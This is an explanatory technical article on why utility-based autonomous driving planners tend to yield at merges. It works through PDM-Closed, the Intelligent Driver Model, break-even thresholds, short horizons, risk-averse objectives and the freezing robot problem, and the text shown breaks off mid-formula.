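# Conservative and assertive behaviour in autonomous driving planners: why utility-based planners tend to yield

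## What does a utility-based driving planner do, and what counts as yielding?

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides, several times a second, which path the car will follow over the next few seconds and how fast. A utility-based planner lists some manoeuvres the car could carry out, calculates a number for each (its utility or, with the sign flipped, its cost), and chooses the one with the highest utility. Cars with these planners often wait where a competent human driver would go, for example at dense merges, unprotected turns and four-way stops. This caution depends on the weights in the utility, how the planner predicts other traffic, how far ahead it looks, and which manoeuvres it lists, so choosing by utility does not make it inevitable.

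A merge involves all four. In this example, the ego vehicle, the automated car whose planner is under discussion, is on a ramp that runs beside a main lane and then ends. Traffic in the main lane has priority. It is dense and moves at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with gaps of about 18 metres between bumpers, except for one gap of 22 metres. The ego vehicle has to be in that lane before the ramp ends.

### The planning loop

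The planner first uses the position and speed of each nearby vehicle to predict where that vehicle will be at each moment of the next few seconds. It then generates candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, which are paths with a time attached to every point. In one, the ego vehicle might brake and stay on the ramp; in another, it might speed up and move into the 22-metre gap. The planner scores every candidate against the predictions and sends the best one to a controller, which steers and brakes to follow the first moments of it. By then new sensor data have arrived, so the planner discards the rest of the trajectory and starts again.

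Many planners complete the forecast before evaluating any candidate and then keep it fixed, a design called predict-then-plan. In the ramp example, the car behind the 22-metre gap therefore has the same predicted speed whether or not the ego vehicle moves over. An interaction-aware planner instead forecasts how that driver would respond to each candidate.

A generic utility for a candidate τ looks like this:

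$$U(\tau, y) = -w_1\,\text{risk}(\tau, y) + w_2\,\text{progress}(\tau) - w_3\,\text{discomfort}(\tau) - w_4\,\text{violations}(\tau)$$

Here *y* is one possible future for the surrounding traffic, and the four terms stand for collision risk, distance gained, harsh acceleration or jerk, and broken traffic rules. The weights *w* set the trade-offs between these terms, such as how many metres of progress make up for a given rise in risk. If the forecast contains several futures with probabilities *p*<sub>k</sub>, the planner averages over them to get the expected utility, Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> *U*(τ, *y*<sub>k</sub>).

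Working planners often don't use a plain sum. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives the general form of two widely used planner scores. Terms for hard rules such as "no collision" multiply the total, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Only the softer terms, such as comfort and progress, are added together and can compensate for one another.

The stretch of future that the planner scores is its horizon. The horizon moves forward with every new plan, so the method is called receding-horizon planning. Its main advantage is that it corrects bad forecasts quickly, but it ignores anything past the horizon unless the designer adds a term for it. With a horizon of four seconds, a planner on the ramp considers about 40 metres of road ahead. If the car ends up standing there for twenty seconds, replanning ten times a second, the planner chooses to wait two hundred times. Each time, it compares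 waiting with its other options over only the next four seconds, so it never evaluates the twenty-second wait as a whole.

### A planner simple enough to follow by hand

The best-known simple planner of this kind is PDM-Closed, which *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced for nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded city traffic. Researchers still use the planner as a baseline, and its scoring rule has itself become a benchmark.

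PDM-Closed's forecast assumes that every other road user keeps its current speed and direction. The forecast covers eight seconds, but PDM-Closed scores its candidates over only the first four to save computing time.

The candidates come from the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for how a car follows the one ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce jams on German motorways. In its usual form it gives a car's acceleration as

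$$a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr), \quad \text{where} \quad s^* = s_0 + T v + v\,\Delta v / (2\sqrt{ab})$$

The car's speed is *v*, and *v*<sub>0</sub> is the speed it would settle at on an empty road. The maximum acceleration is *a*. The exponent δ, usually 4, controls how late the acceleration tapers off as the car nears *v*<sub>0</sub>. The actual gap to the car in front is *s*. The desired gap, *s*\*, has three parts: a standstill distance *s*<sub>0</sub>, a time gap *T* multiplied by the speed, and a part that grows with Δ*v*, the rate at which the car is closing on the one in front. The comfortable braking rate is *b*. On an open road, the final term in the bracket is close to zero and the car speeds up. As the actual gap shrinks towards the desired gap, the term approaches 1 and the acceleration falls towards zero. When the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap,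 the car brakes.

Typical values are a desired speed of 15 m/s, a standstill distance of 1 metre, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses these values for the simulated traffic in its benchmark. At a steady 10 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 18 metres between cars, which is the spacing used in the ramp scene.

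PDM-Closed runs the formula for the ego vehicle at five target speeds: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit. Dauner and colleagues first tried a single target speed and found that any one value made the car either aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. For each speed, the planner also tries three positions, on the lane's centreline and one metre to either side, which gives fifteen candidates. It runs each candidate through a quick simulation that includes the car's steering and inertia, then chooses among them by score.

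*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that took over the scoring rule, writes it in a compact form, and *PlanWAM* (2026) was still using the same formula in October 2026:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* drops to zero if the ego vehicle is predicted to cause a collision with another road user, and *DAC* drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either one reduces the candidate's whole score to zero. *TTC* (time to collision) is 1 unless the ego vehicle, projected straight ahead at constant speed, would soon hit something. *EP* is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a safe plan could achieve. *C* is the comfort of the ego vehicle's own passengers, and the formula has no term for how hard other road users have to brake. A candidate that gives up all its progress loses five twelfths of the score, while one that brakes harshly loses two twelfths.

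PDM-Closed selects the highest-scoring candidate. If even that one would collide within two seconds, the planner overrides it with an emergency stop. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of each plan it receives.

Now put this planner on the ramp. All fifteen candidates follow the ego vehicle's own lane, and a shift of one metre does not take a car into the next one. If the ramp runs alongside the main lane, as in the scene above, none of the fifteen ends in the 22-metre gap. PDM-Closed can only choose how fast to approach the end of the ramp. Here the waiting comes from the list of manoeuvres, and no change to the weights would cure it. (Some maps draw a ramp's centreline so that it flows into the main lane. There PDM-Closed can follow the line in, and any caution it shows has to come from the forecast or the score.)

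Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested how much the list of candidate manoeuvres affects a planner's performance. They kept the forecast and the style of scoring and added candidates that move into other lanes along the route. On interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes, the score rose from about 42 to 64 out of 100. PDM-Closed scored 43 with the same number of candidates but without the added lane changes. Part of the gain arises because interPlan gives credit for lane changes towards the goal, but the comparison separates the effect of the kind of manoeuvre from the effect of the number of candidates.

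### Yielding, and how it differs from caution

Yielding means letting another road user take contested space first, whether or not waiting is the right choice. A car that lets a 10-metre gap go by has yielded, as any sensible driver would. Conservative driving means waiting when a competent driver would have gone safely. Assertive driving means taking the contested space when that is safe and others can adjust comfortably. Aggressive driving means taking it when that endangers others or makes them brake hard.

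With the values above, the IDM formula can put rough numbers on these words by estimating how hard the driver behind has to brake at the moment a 4-metre ego vehicle enters the 22-metre gap. Only the car behind matters here because, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) observes of lane changes, the ego vehicle can influence the traffic behind it but has no direct effect on the traffic ahead.

| What the ego vehicle does | Braking by the car behind | Term |
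|---|---|---|
| Enters at 10 m/s, 12 m ahead of the car behind | 1.0 m/s² | assertive |
| Enters at the same spot at 7 m/s | 4.1 m/s² | aggressive in its effect |
| Enters at 10 m/s, 5 m ahead of the car behind | 9.4 m/s² | aggressive |
| Lets the 22 m gap pass | none | yielding, and conservative |
| Lets a 10 m gap pass | none | yielding, not conservative |

As the second row shows, entering slowly quadruples the braking behind, though it may seem careful. Stopping at the end of the ramp is worse. At matched speed, the ego vehicle needs a little under 10 metres of clear road behind it to keep the other driver's braking within the comfortable 2 m/s². From a standstill it needs about 31 metres, and no gap in this lane is that long. A planner that declines the 22-metre gap and stops therefore can't merge gently unless another driver makes room.

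Traffic law makes a similar distinction. Under the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who must give way may not go on if doing so might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. A merge can therefore count as giving way if the driver behind only has to ease off the accelerator slightly, but not if that driver has to brake at 9 m/s².

### Four measures and their blind spots

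Studies of merging mostly report some mix of merge rate, time to merge, collisions and the braking imposed on others. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, used the first three in a tighter version of the ramp scene, with traffic at about 5 m/s and some gaps under 2 metres. They ran each planner through 1,000 simulated merges and recorded a time-out if the car had not got 50 metres past the merge point within 50 seconds. They used time-outs as a stand-in for the freezing robot problem, in which a planner finds every way forward unsafe and stops.

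Merge rate is the share of runs in which the car merges before such a time limit. A smooth merge at traffic speed and a lurch from standstill after 49 seconds count equally, and the rate depends on the limit the experimenter chooses. Time to merge measures the delay, but averaging it over completed merges leaves out the runs with the worst delays, those in which the car never merged.

Collision counts mislead in two ways. First, a planner can avoid collisions by never leaving the ramp. When Bouton and colleagues trained a driving policy in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay put. Second, counts of at-fault collisions can leave out ones the planner helped cause. Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which follow nuPlan's, a stationary ego vehicle is never at fault, and *NAVSIM* also ignores collisions that happen while the ego vehicle is stationary. If the ego vehicle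 stops abruptly on the ramp and the car behind runs into it, the collision is not counted as the planner's fault.

Slower planners do not reliably collide less. In the 2019 experiment, the search-based planner that assumed nobody would ever yield was the slowest and timed out most often, but it still collided in far more than 1 per cent of runs. The planner that assumed everybody would yield was the fastest and also collided often. For the 2026 benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues tested a newer kind of planner, a single network trained to drive in a cautious, normal or aggressive style. Among simulated IDM drivers, the aggressive style collided most, but the cautious style collided slightly more than the normal one. The researchers attribute this to hesitation provoking conflicts in dense traffic. The difference is small and the explanation is their interpretation, though it is consistent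 with the slow-merge calculation.

Braking imposed on others comes closest to the line between assertive and aggressive, and it is the hardest of the four to measure well because it requires other drivers who react. Replayed recordings of traffic don't react. IDM traffic does, but *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (2023) points out that the model has no explicit reaction time and behaves more like adaptive cruise control than like a person. It also brakes harder than the comfortable rate whenever a gap gets too short, as *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) notes, whereas a human driver may tolerate a short gap for a few seconds while it opens up again. For that reason, the figures in the table above probably overstate some of the braking. In June 2026, *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) still judged the testing of how simulated traffic reacts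 to be insufficient and proposed a benchmark for it. Until such tests mature, imposed braking is better for comparing two planners in the same simulated traffic than for predicting their effect on real drivers. A study that records it only in the main lane will also miss the drivers on the ramp who have to brake behind a waiting ego vehicle.

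## Why does maximising expected utility favour waiting?

A crash is far worse than a few seconds of delay, so a planner that maximises expected utility goes only when its estimated probability that the other driver will give way is close to 1. How close it must be depends on the penalties assigned to a conflict and to waiting. Both penalties are modelling choices, and modest changes to them can turn a car that almost always waits into one that always goes.

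### The break-even rule

Suppose the ego vehicle is on the ramp, next to a gap that it can use only if the driver behind the gap eases off. The planner compares two manoeuvres, going now and waiting, and estimates the probability *q* that the driver will give way. Going costs nothing if the driver gives way and *C* if not. Waiting costs *d* in either case. The expected cost of going is (1 − *q*)*C*, and the planner goes only if that is less than *d*:

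$$(1-q)\,C < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 1 - \frac{d}{C}$$

Suppose penalties are measured in seconds of delay and the planner works in one-second steps, so waiting one step has a penalty of 1. Setting *C* to 1,000 makes a conflict as bad as about 17 minutes of delay. The planner then goes only if *q* exceeds 0.999. If the other driver gives way 99 times in 100, going has an expected penalty of 10 and waiting has a penalty of 1, so the ego vehicle waits.

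This planner waits because the penalty for going when it should have waited is a thousand times the penalty for waiting when it could have gone. It is not risk-averse, because it weights each outcome only by its probability.

Such a high threshold also requires a very precise forecast. To show with 95 per cent confidence that drivers fail to give way less than once in 1,000 times, an engineer would need about 3,000 observations without a single failure. For a threshold of 0.95, about 60 would be enough. If the true probability that a driver gives way is 0.9995 and the forecast is 0.998, the error is only 0.15 percentage points, but it changes the decision from going to waiting.

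The ratio of *C* to *d* can be hard to read off a planner's weights. The merge planner in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) has a collision reward of −1,000,000, while its comfort and lane terms have coefficients of 100 and 200. But the lane term multiplies 200 by the squared distance from the centre of the target lane. If that distance is in metres and the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, each step in the centre of the adjacent lane reduces the reward by 2,450, and the ratio is about 400 to 1.

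Changing only the cost weights can change which manoeuvre a planner chooses. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a language model to turn descriptions of a merge into cost weights. The car yielded and kept its distance when the description asked for a clear and safe gap, though it was slow to regain speed afterwards. It accelerated and crashed when the description ruled out any risk of collision.

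Published collision weights are often too low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a general form of the break-even rule to nine reward functions from research on learned driving. For each one, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally well. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Seven even preferred a drive that ends in a crash halfway to not setting out at all. (One of the nine was for a racing game.)

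The *NAVSIM* score also has a low threshold. A smooth merge can score 1, a collision scores 0, and waiting without any progress scores 7/12, so a planner that averaged this score over several possible futures would go whenever *q* exceeded about 0.58. This threshold does not apply to PDM-Closed, because it uses a single forecast in which the other car is either in the way or not.

### How a short horizon hides the cost of waiting

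In dense traffic, a car that waits one second will probably have to wait another. Suppose a free gap, one the car can enter without anyone's cooperation, appears with probability 0.02 in each step. The ego vehicle will then wait 1/0.02 = 50 steps on average, so the delay penalty *d* should be about 50, which lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.95.

A planner that looks one step ahead counts only 1 of those 50. With a horizon of *N* steps, it counts (1 − 0.98<sup>*N*</sup>)/0.02.

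| Horizon | Cost of waiting that the planner counts | Goes only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.999 |
| 4 seconds | 3.9 | 0.996 |
| 10 seconds | 9.1 | 0.991 |
| 40 seconds | 27.7 | 0.972 |
| no limit | 50 | 0.95 |

If a driver gives way with probability 0.97, going has an expected cost of 30, while waiting for a free gap has an average cost of 50. But the one-step planner compares 30 with 1, the cost of waiting one step, so it postpones the merge at every replan until a free gap appears. Even a 40-second horizon, far longer than the few seconds most planners use, is slightly too short to change the decision.

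*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure called "horizon-reset procrastination". The tasks were simulated goal-reaching ones, such as pushing an object into position, rather than driving. The original training method rewarded a controller for being at the goal at the end of its plan. Every replan moved that end further into the future, so the controller kept approaching the goal without arriving. Its plans came closest to the goal at the fifth and last step, even when the goal was one step away.

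The researchers then rewarded the controller for reaching the goal at the same time as in the recorded data and for staying there afterwards. In the pushing task, the retrained controller replanned at every step and succeeded in about 94 per cent of trials. A conventional search planner succeeded in 34 per cent when it replanned at every step and in 90 per cent when it carried out five steps before replanning. Small differences mean little with 50 trials each, but the gap between 34 and 90 per cent is large, so more frequent replanning can evidently make delay worse.

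The designer can correct the one-step planner in the ramp example by adding a terminal cost, an estimate of all costs after the horizon. If still being on the ramp has a terminal cost of 50, the planner correctly calculates the cost of waiting as 1 + 0.98 × 50 = 50.

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy in simulated motorway traffic that reacted to the truck. With a one-step horizon, the truck crashed in 86 per cent of runs without a terminal cost and in none with a terminal cost learned by reinforcement learning.

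In that experiment, the short horizon made the planner drive recklessly. It held its speed behind slower vehicles because the coming collision lay beyond its horizon. At a merge, a short horizon mostly leaves out delay, so it makes the planner drive cautiously.

Hamze and colleagues also let the learned policy drive the truck alone. It had no crashes either, but it kept large gaps and averaged 20.8 m/s, compared with about 22.6 m/s for the planners that looked three to five steps ahead without a terminal cost. The researchers attribute this caution to the large collision penalty in training. A terminal cost learned this way therefore makes the planner somewhat more cautious too, and the truck that used it averaged about 21 m/s.

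A longer horizon does not always get a stationary vehicle moving. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) analyses vehicles that cannot move directly sideways, using costs that grow with the square of the error and of the control input. It describes cases in which the shape of the cost function makes standing still the only optimal plan from some starting positions, however long the horizon.

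The figure of 50 also assumes that the ego vehicle can only take the present gap or wait for a free one. If a driver who gives way with probability 0.99 appears in half of the steps without a free gap, the expected penalty for waiting for either opportunity is only about 12, and the threshold rises to 0.988. But a car that has stopped at the end of the ramp needs a much longer gap than a moving one, which increases the penalty for waiting.

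### What happens after a conflict

So far, *C* has stood for a conflict in which the other driver does not give way. Most such conflicts don't end in a crash, because somebody brakes. If a crash costs 1,000 and only 1 conflict in 100 becomes a crash, the expected cost of a conflict is 10. The true cost of waiting is 50, so going has a lower expected cost even if the other driver is certain not to give way, and a planner following the rule would always go.

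| Cost of waiting that the planner counts | Every conflict is a crash | 1 conflict in 100 is a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one step) | go if *q* exceeds 0.999 | go if *q* exceeds 0.90 |
| 50 (the whole wait) | go if *q* exceeds 0.95 | always go |

All four cells use the same crash cost and describe the same road. A predict-then-plan design tends towards the left-hand column because it predicts that the other car will not brake for the ego vehicle. The right-hand column requires a model of how drivers react near a collision, and the result is sensitive to that model. For example, if 1 conflict in 10 becomes a crash, the expected cost of a conflict is 100, and a planner that counts the whole wait needs *q* to exceed 0.5.

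"Always go" is also poor advice because it gives no weight to the other driver's emergency braking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) sets up a merge in which the car behind can cause a rule violation by braking too little, which leaves too short a gap, or too hard, which violates a separate rule on imposed braking. A penalty for that braking is one of several terms designers can add to the utility, and it would restore a threshold for going.

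Some planners avoid predicting crashes. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*, argue that computing the real collision probability over everyone's possible reactions is almost intractable. They define risk as the probability that the ego vehicle will need a harsh evasive reaction, whether or not a crash follows. Such reactions are much more common than crashes, so a planner that weighted each one as heavily as a crash would be far too cautious. Wang and colleagues instead learn the weight on risk from human drivers' decisions.

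Deliberate overestimates have a similar effect. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) builds on a method that is guaranteed never to underestimate the probability of collision. This is useful for a safety check, but if the estimate of 1 − *q* is ten times too high, a planner that should go when *q* exceeds 0.95 waits until the true *q* exceeds 0.995.

A poor model can also make a car slow without making it safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) compared several merging strategies in simulation. The strategy that ignored the rear driver's behaviour took the longest to merge on average. With this strategy, the car had to brake hard to avoid a collision in every trial where that driver was uncooperative.

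### Worst cases and risk-averse objectives

Many planners go beyond expected cost and give bad outcomes extra weight. This usually raises the threshold, but by very different amounts.

The most extreme method assumes the worst case, so if there is any chance that the other driver won't give way, going carries the full penalty of 1,000 and the planner never goes. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) rejects this objective as overly conservative because it treats the other driver as an adversary. The paper instead maximises expected reward subject to a chance constraint, which caps the probability of an unsafe outcome at a chosen level ε.

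In the merge example, a chance constraint with ε = 0.01 forbids going unless *q* is at least 0.99, whatever the delay. This raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 for a planner that counts the whole wait, but does not affect the one-step planner, which already requires 0.999.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. The CVaR of going is (1 − *q*)*C*/α when the probability of conflict is below α, so the threshold becomes 1 − α*d*/*C*. With α = 0.1, the planner accepts a tenth of the conflict probability that a planner using expected cost would accept. Setting α to 1 gives the break-even rule, and as α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst-case cost.

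| Objective | Threshold if waiting costs 1 | Threshold if waiting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost with a 1% chance constraint | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 0.9999 | 0.995 |
| Worst case | never goes | never goes |

The CVaR row uses a fixed delay for waiting, but waits vary too. In the example, the longest tenth of waits average about 164 seconds. A planner that applies CVaR to both options compares (1 − *q*)*C*/0.1 with 164, so its threshold is 0.984 instead of 0.995. Using CVaR for crashes but an average for delay therefore adds caution that the designer may not have intended.

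A third measure, entropic risk, averages an exponential of the cost, with a parameter θ that sets how strongly large losses count. In the example, with a waiting cost of 50, θ = 0.001 gives a threshold of 0.970 and θ = 0.01 gives 0.99997. Chandra, Wang and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, note that if the parameter is too extreme, the cost goes to infinity, which control theorists call "neurotic breakdown". They also describe simulations in which risk-averse drivers generally yielded to risk-seeking ones.

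Real planners often apply these measures to distances. Hamze and colleagues enforce their chance constraint by lengthening the required gap by a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the other vehicle's predicted position. At a 5 per cent risk level, the multiple is 1.64, while the CVaR formula in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) gives 2.06.

In the 22-metre gap on the ramp, entering at traffic speed leaves the car behind about 2 metres more than it needs to brake comfortably. The gap satisfies the chance constraint only if σ is below about 1.2 metres, and the CVaR limit only if σ is below about 1 metre. If the planner's estimate of the other car's speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, σ grows to at least 1 metre after two seconds and 1.5 metres after three. So looking further ahead can make a risk-averse planner more cautious, even though it corrects the planner's estimate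 of the disadvantage of waiting.

The extra margin is worth having where the planner would otherwise take risks. In the truck experiment, Hamze and colleagues compared planners that allowed for uncertainty with planners that did not. At a two-step horizon, the planner with the learned terminal cost had no collisions even without the wider margins, and adding them more than doubled its cost per step, from 257 to 585. At three steps, the wider margins reduced the collision rate from 1 per cent to zero and cut the cost from 1,015 to 329.

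Designers also use constraints because very large collision weights are hard to learn from. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed that if ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, keeping the accident probability below *p* requires a penalty far larger than 1/*p*, which is far more than a billion for one accident in a billion manoeuvres. Such rare, enormous penalties make the training signal extremely noisy. The paper proposed learning only the comfort and strategy of driving, and leaving safety to hard constraints outside the learned part.

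In *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2022), two simulated cars merged into one lane. With a collision weight of 1, they failed to avoid each other. A weight of 400 made one car slow down for the other, but the result was still less safe than with an explicit chance constraint.

However, a constraint of zero risk at every step may leave no permitted action, as *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out. That paper allows a limited amount of risk but penalises it. Another compromise is to limit pessimism to the near future. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst-case cost for the first part of each trajectory and the expected cost after that. The first movements then have to be safe whatever other road users do, but the planner does not reject a whole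 merge because of one unlikely future several seconds away.

### When waiting is the right choice

None of this makes yielding a mistake in general. The crash penalty of 1,000 seconds is an illustration, and a realistic figure is probably much higher. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) also measure the collision penalty in seconds. They set it at 100 seconds in their vehicle's controller, and found that 3 seconds best fitted the behaviour of 27 volunteers who walked across the vehicle's path. But the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a safety operator could stop it at any time. Soni and Fox would expect the figure for people in real traffic to be something like millions of seconds.

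With a crash cost of one million, the planner still proceeds only if *q* exceeds 0.995, even when its calculation includes the whole 50-second wait and only a 1 in 100 chance that a conflict becomes a crash. It therefore yields to a driver who gives way 99 times in 100, which is the right choice if those inputs are correct.

Waiting can also add little delay. In one run in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023), the ego vehicle merged in front of another car and finished after 11.9 seconds. In another, it assessed that merge as unsafe, let the car pass and finished after 12.9 seconds. A one-step planner's estimate of the delay is roughly accurate when the next usable gap is immediately behind the first.

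An engineer can find out why a particular car waits by correcting the planner's inputs one at a time. The engineer can first base the penalty for waiting on the average delay that cars at that spot actually face. If the planner now goes, its short horizon caused the wait. If it still waits, the engineer can also replace its forecast with measured rates of giving way and of crashing. If it then goes, its model was poor. If it still waits, the caution comes from the collision weight or the risk measure, and is justified only if those are right.

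Stopping after the first correction is risky because errors can offset each other. Suppose a crash has a utility of −1,000 and 1 conflict in 10 becomes a crash, but the planner uses a rate of 1 in 100 and counts only one second of waiting. It goes when *q* exceeds 0.90, although the correct threshold is 0.5. Correcting only the horizon would make this overcautious planner go whatever the value of *q*.

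## Why can a planner find every gap blocked?

The break-even rule assumes a fixed probability *q* that another driver will give way. On a real road, *q* depends partly on what the ego vehicle does, because a driver is more likely to ease off for a car that is edging over than for one standing at the end of the ramp. Predict-then-plan designs ignore this influence, so in dense traffic such a planner may find no gap that it classifies as safe. If safety is a hard constraint, the planner then waits, however large the penalty for delay.

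### A forecast that ignores the ego vehicle

Let τ be a candidate trajectory and *y* the future motion of the surrounding traffic, as in the utility formula. An interaction-aware planner evaluates τ with the forecast *p*(*y* | τ), which can differ from one candidate to the next. A predict-then-plan design uses a single forecast, *p*(*y*), for all of them. It therefore assumes that

$$p(y \mid \tau) = p(y) \quad \text{for every candidate } \tau$$

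The planner can still allow for the chance that a driver will yield. A forecast learned from recorded merges might put the chance that the driver behind the gap eases off at 30 per cent. But the planner uses the same 30 per cent whether a candidate plan moves to the edge of the lane or brakes to a halt, so it does not score any candidate higher for making the driver more likely to yield.

In light traffic the assumption does little harm, because the ego vehicle can use existing gaps. In the simulations in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), planners based on model predictive control, a receding-horizon method, merged onto a highway flawlessly at low to moderate traffic density. The assumption causes problems when the ego vehicle needs another driver to open a gap.

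### How uncertainty fills a gap

Suppose the ego vehicle is heading for a 20-metre gap. The planner assumes that each neighbouring car holds a constant speed, but its estimate of that speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The standard deviation of the car's forecast position therefore grows by 1 metre per second. If the planner stays two standard deviations clear of both the car in front and the car behind, the usable gap after *t* seconds is 20 − 4*t* metres.

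| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Usable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 16 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 12 m |
| 3 | 3 m | 8 m |
| 4 | 4 m | 4 m |

A typical car is about 4.5 metres long. A planner that would reach the gap in 4 seconds rejects it because the gap it predicts for that moment is shorter than the car. The real gap may still be 20 metres long then. If the ego vehicle holds back, the next plan has the same problem, because entry is still about 4 seconds away.

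Part of this caution comes from the way the planner adds up the margins. Two full margins make sense if the ego vehicle has to fix its position in the gap now. If it can shift forwards or backwards as the gap moves, only the length of the gap matters. When the two cars' errors are independent, the length has a standard deviation of about 5.7 metres after 4 seconds. Subtracting two standard deviations from the 20-metre gap leaves about 8.7 metres, which is enough for the car but allows little safety distance.

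Researchers who saw robots stop in crowds mostly blamed this growth in uncertainty and tried to limit it. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), describes two approaches. One is to model each person's movement more accurately. The other is to hold the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, on the grounds that the robot will replan with new measurements before it gets close to anyone. In the example, capping the standard deviation at 1 metre would leave 16 metres of usable gap at every horizon, so the ego vehicle could go.

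### When a perfect forecast still leaves no path

That remedy works only if a gap exists. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot moving among pedestrians stops or makes unnecessary detours once the crowd becomes complex enough. They argued that better forecasts of each person's movement would not solve it.

Trautman's thesis gives the argument in full. The planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest expected cost, where *c* includes the length of the path and penalties for collisions:

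$$J(\tau) = \int c(\tau, y)\, p(y)\, dy$$

Suppose the forecast is perfect, so the planner knows the one future *y*\* that will happen. The integral reduces to *c*(τ, *y*\*), and the planner must find a path between trajectories that are already fixed. As more people enter the area, their trajectories cover more of it, and the cost of even the best path rises. Uncertainty cannot lower this cost on average, because a planner that must choose before it knows the future does no better than one that knows it.

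In the thesis, this cost rises without limit as the crowd grows. A car on a ramp can avoid it by staying out of the contested lane, which incurs only the cost of delay. Once every way into the lane has a higher cost than that, the planner waits.

A 4.5-metre car that must keep a margin of 3 metres at each end needs a gap of 10.5 metres. An 8-metre gap is therefore 2.5 metres too short, even if the planner knows the other cars' positions to the centimetre. But if the driver behind slows at a gentle 1 m/s² for a little over two seconds, the gap grows by the missing 2.5 metres, which opens a path that was not in the forecast.

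Smaller margins would also create a path. With 1.5 metres at each end, the car needs a gap of only 7.5 metres. At 10 m/s, however, entering that close to the car behind would force its driver to brake very hard, so the planner would have gone from conservative to aggressive driving.

People routinely move aside to open a gap where there was none. One of Trautman's examples is a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. A planner with an exact forecast of their current paths has to go around the whole group, even if they would let it through. Recorded pedestrian data in the thesis show such a group moving apart for a person coming the other way.

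Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied the argument to cars. In their simulation, the ego vehicle had to change lanes before a dead end, but the cars were 4 metres long and the gaps between them only 0.5 to 3 metres, so no gap could hold it even without a safety margin. With steadily moving traffic, the two best conventional planners, which ignored how other cars would react, succeeded in 18 to 36 per cent of runs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in about 87 to 90 per cent by repeatedly edging towards the other lane until another car made room.

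The conventional planners succeeded at all partly because they checked only the first quarter or half of each six-second trajectory for collisions. Saxena and colleagues report that checking too little caused crashes and checking too much caused freezing. Here, a longer look-ahead makes a planner more conservative because the later part of the trajectory appears to collide with cars that would in fact have slowed down. The success rates also depend on the simulated drivers, who slowed for the ego vehicle with a set probability at each step and always cooperated once it was directly in front of them.

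### Forecasting everyone together

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the robot and the people together. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for each of them. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. The model then multiplies the forecasts by an interaction term ψ:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

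Here *f*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's path, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>n</sub> are the people's paths, *z* is the sensor data, and *Z* scales the total probability to 1. The product includes a forecast of the robot's path, in which paths that reach its destination are the most probable.

The interaction term contains one factor for each pair and each time step:

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

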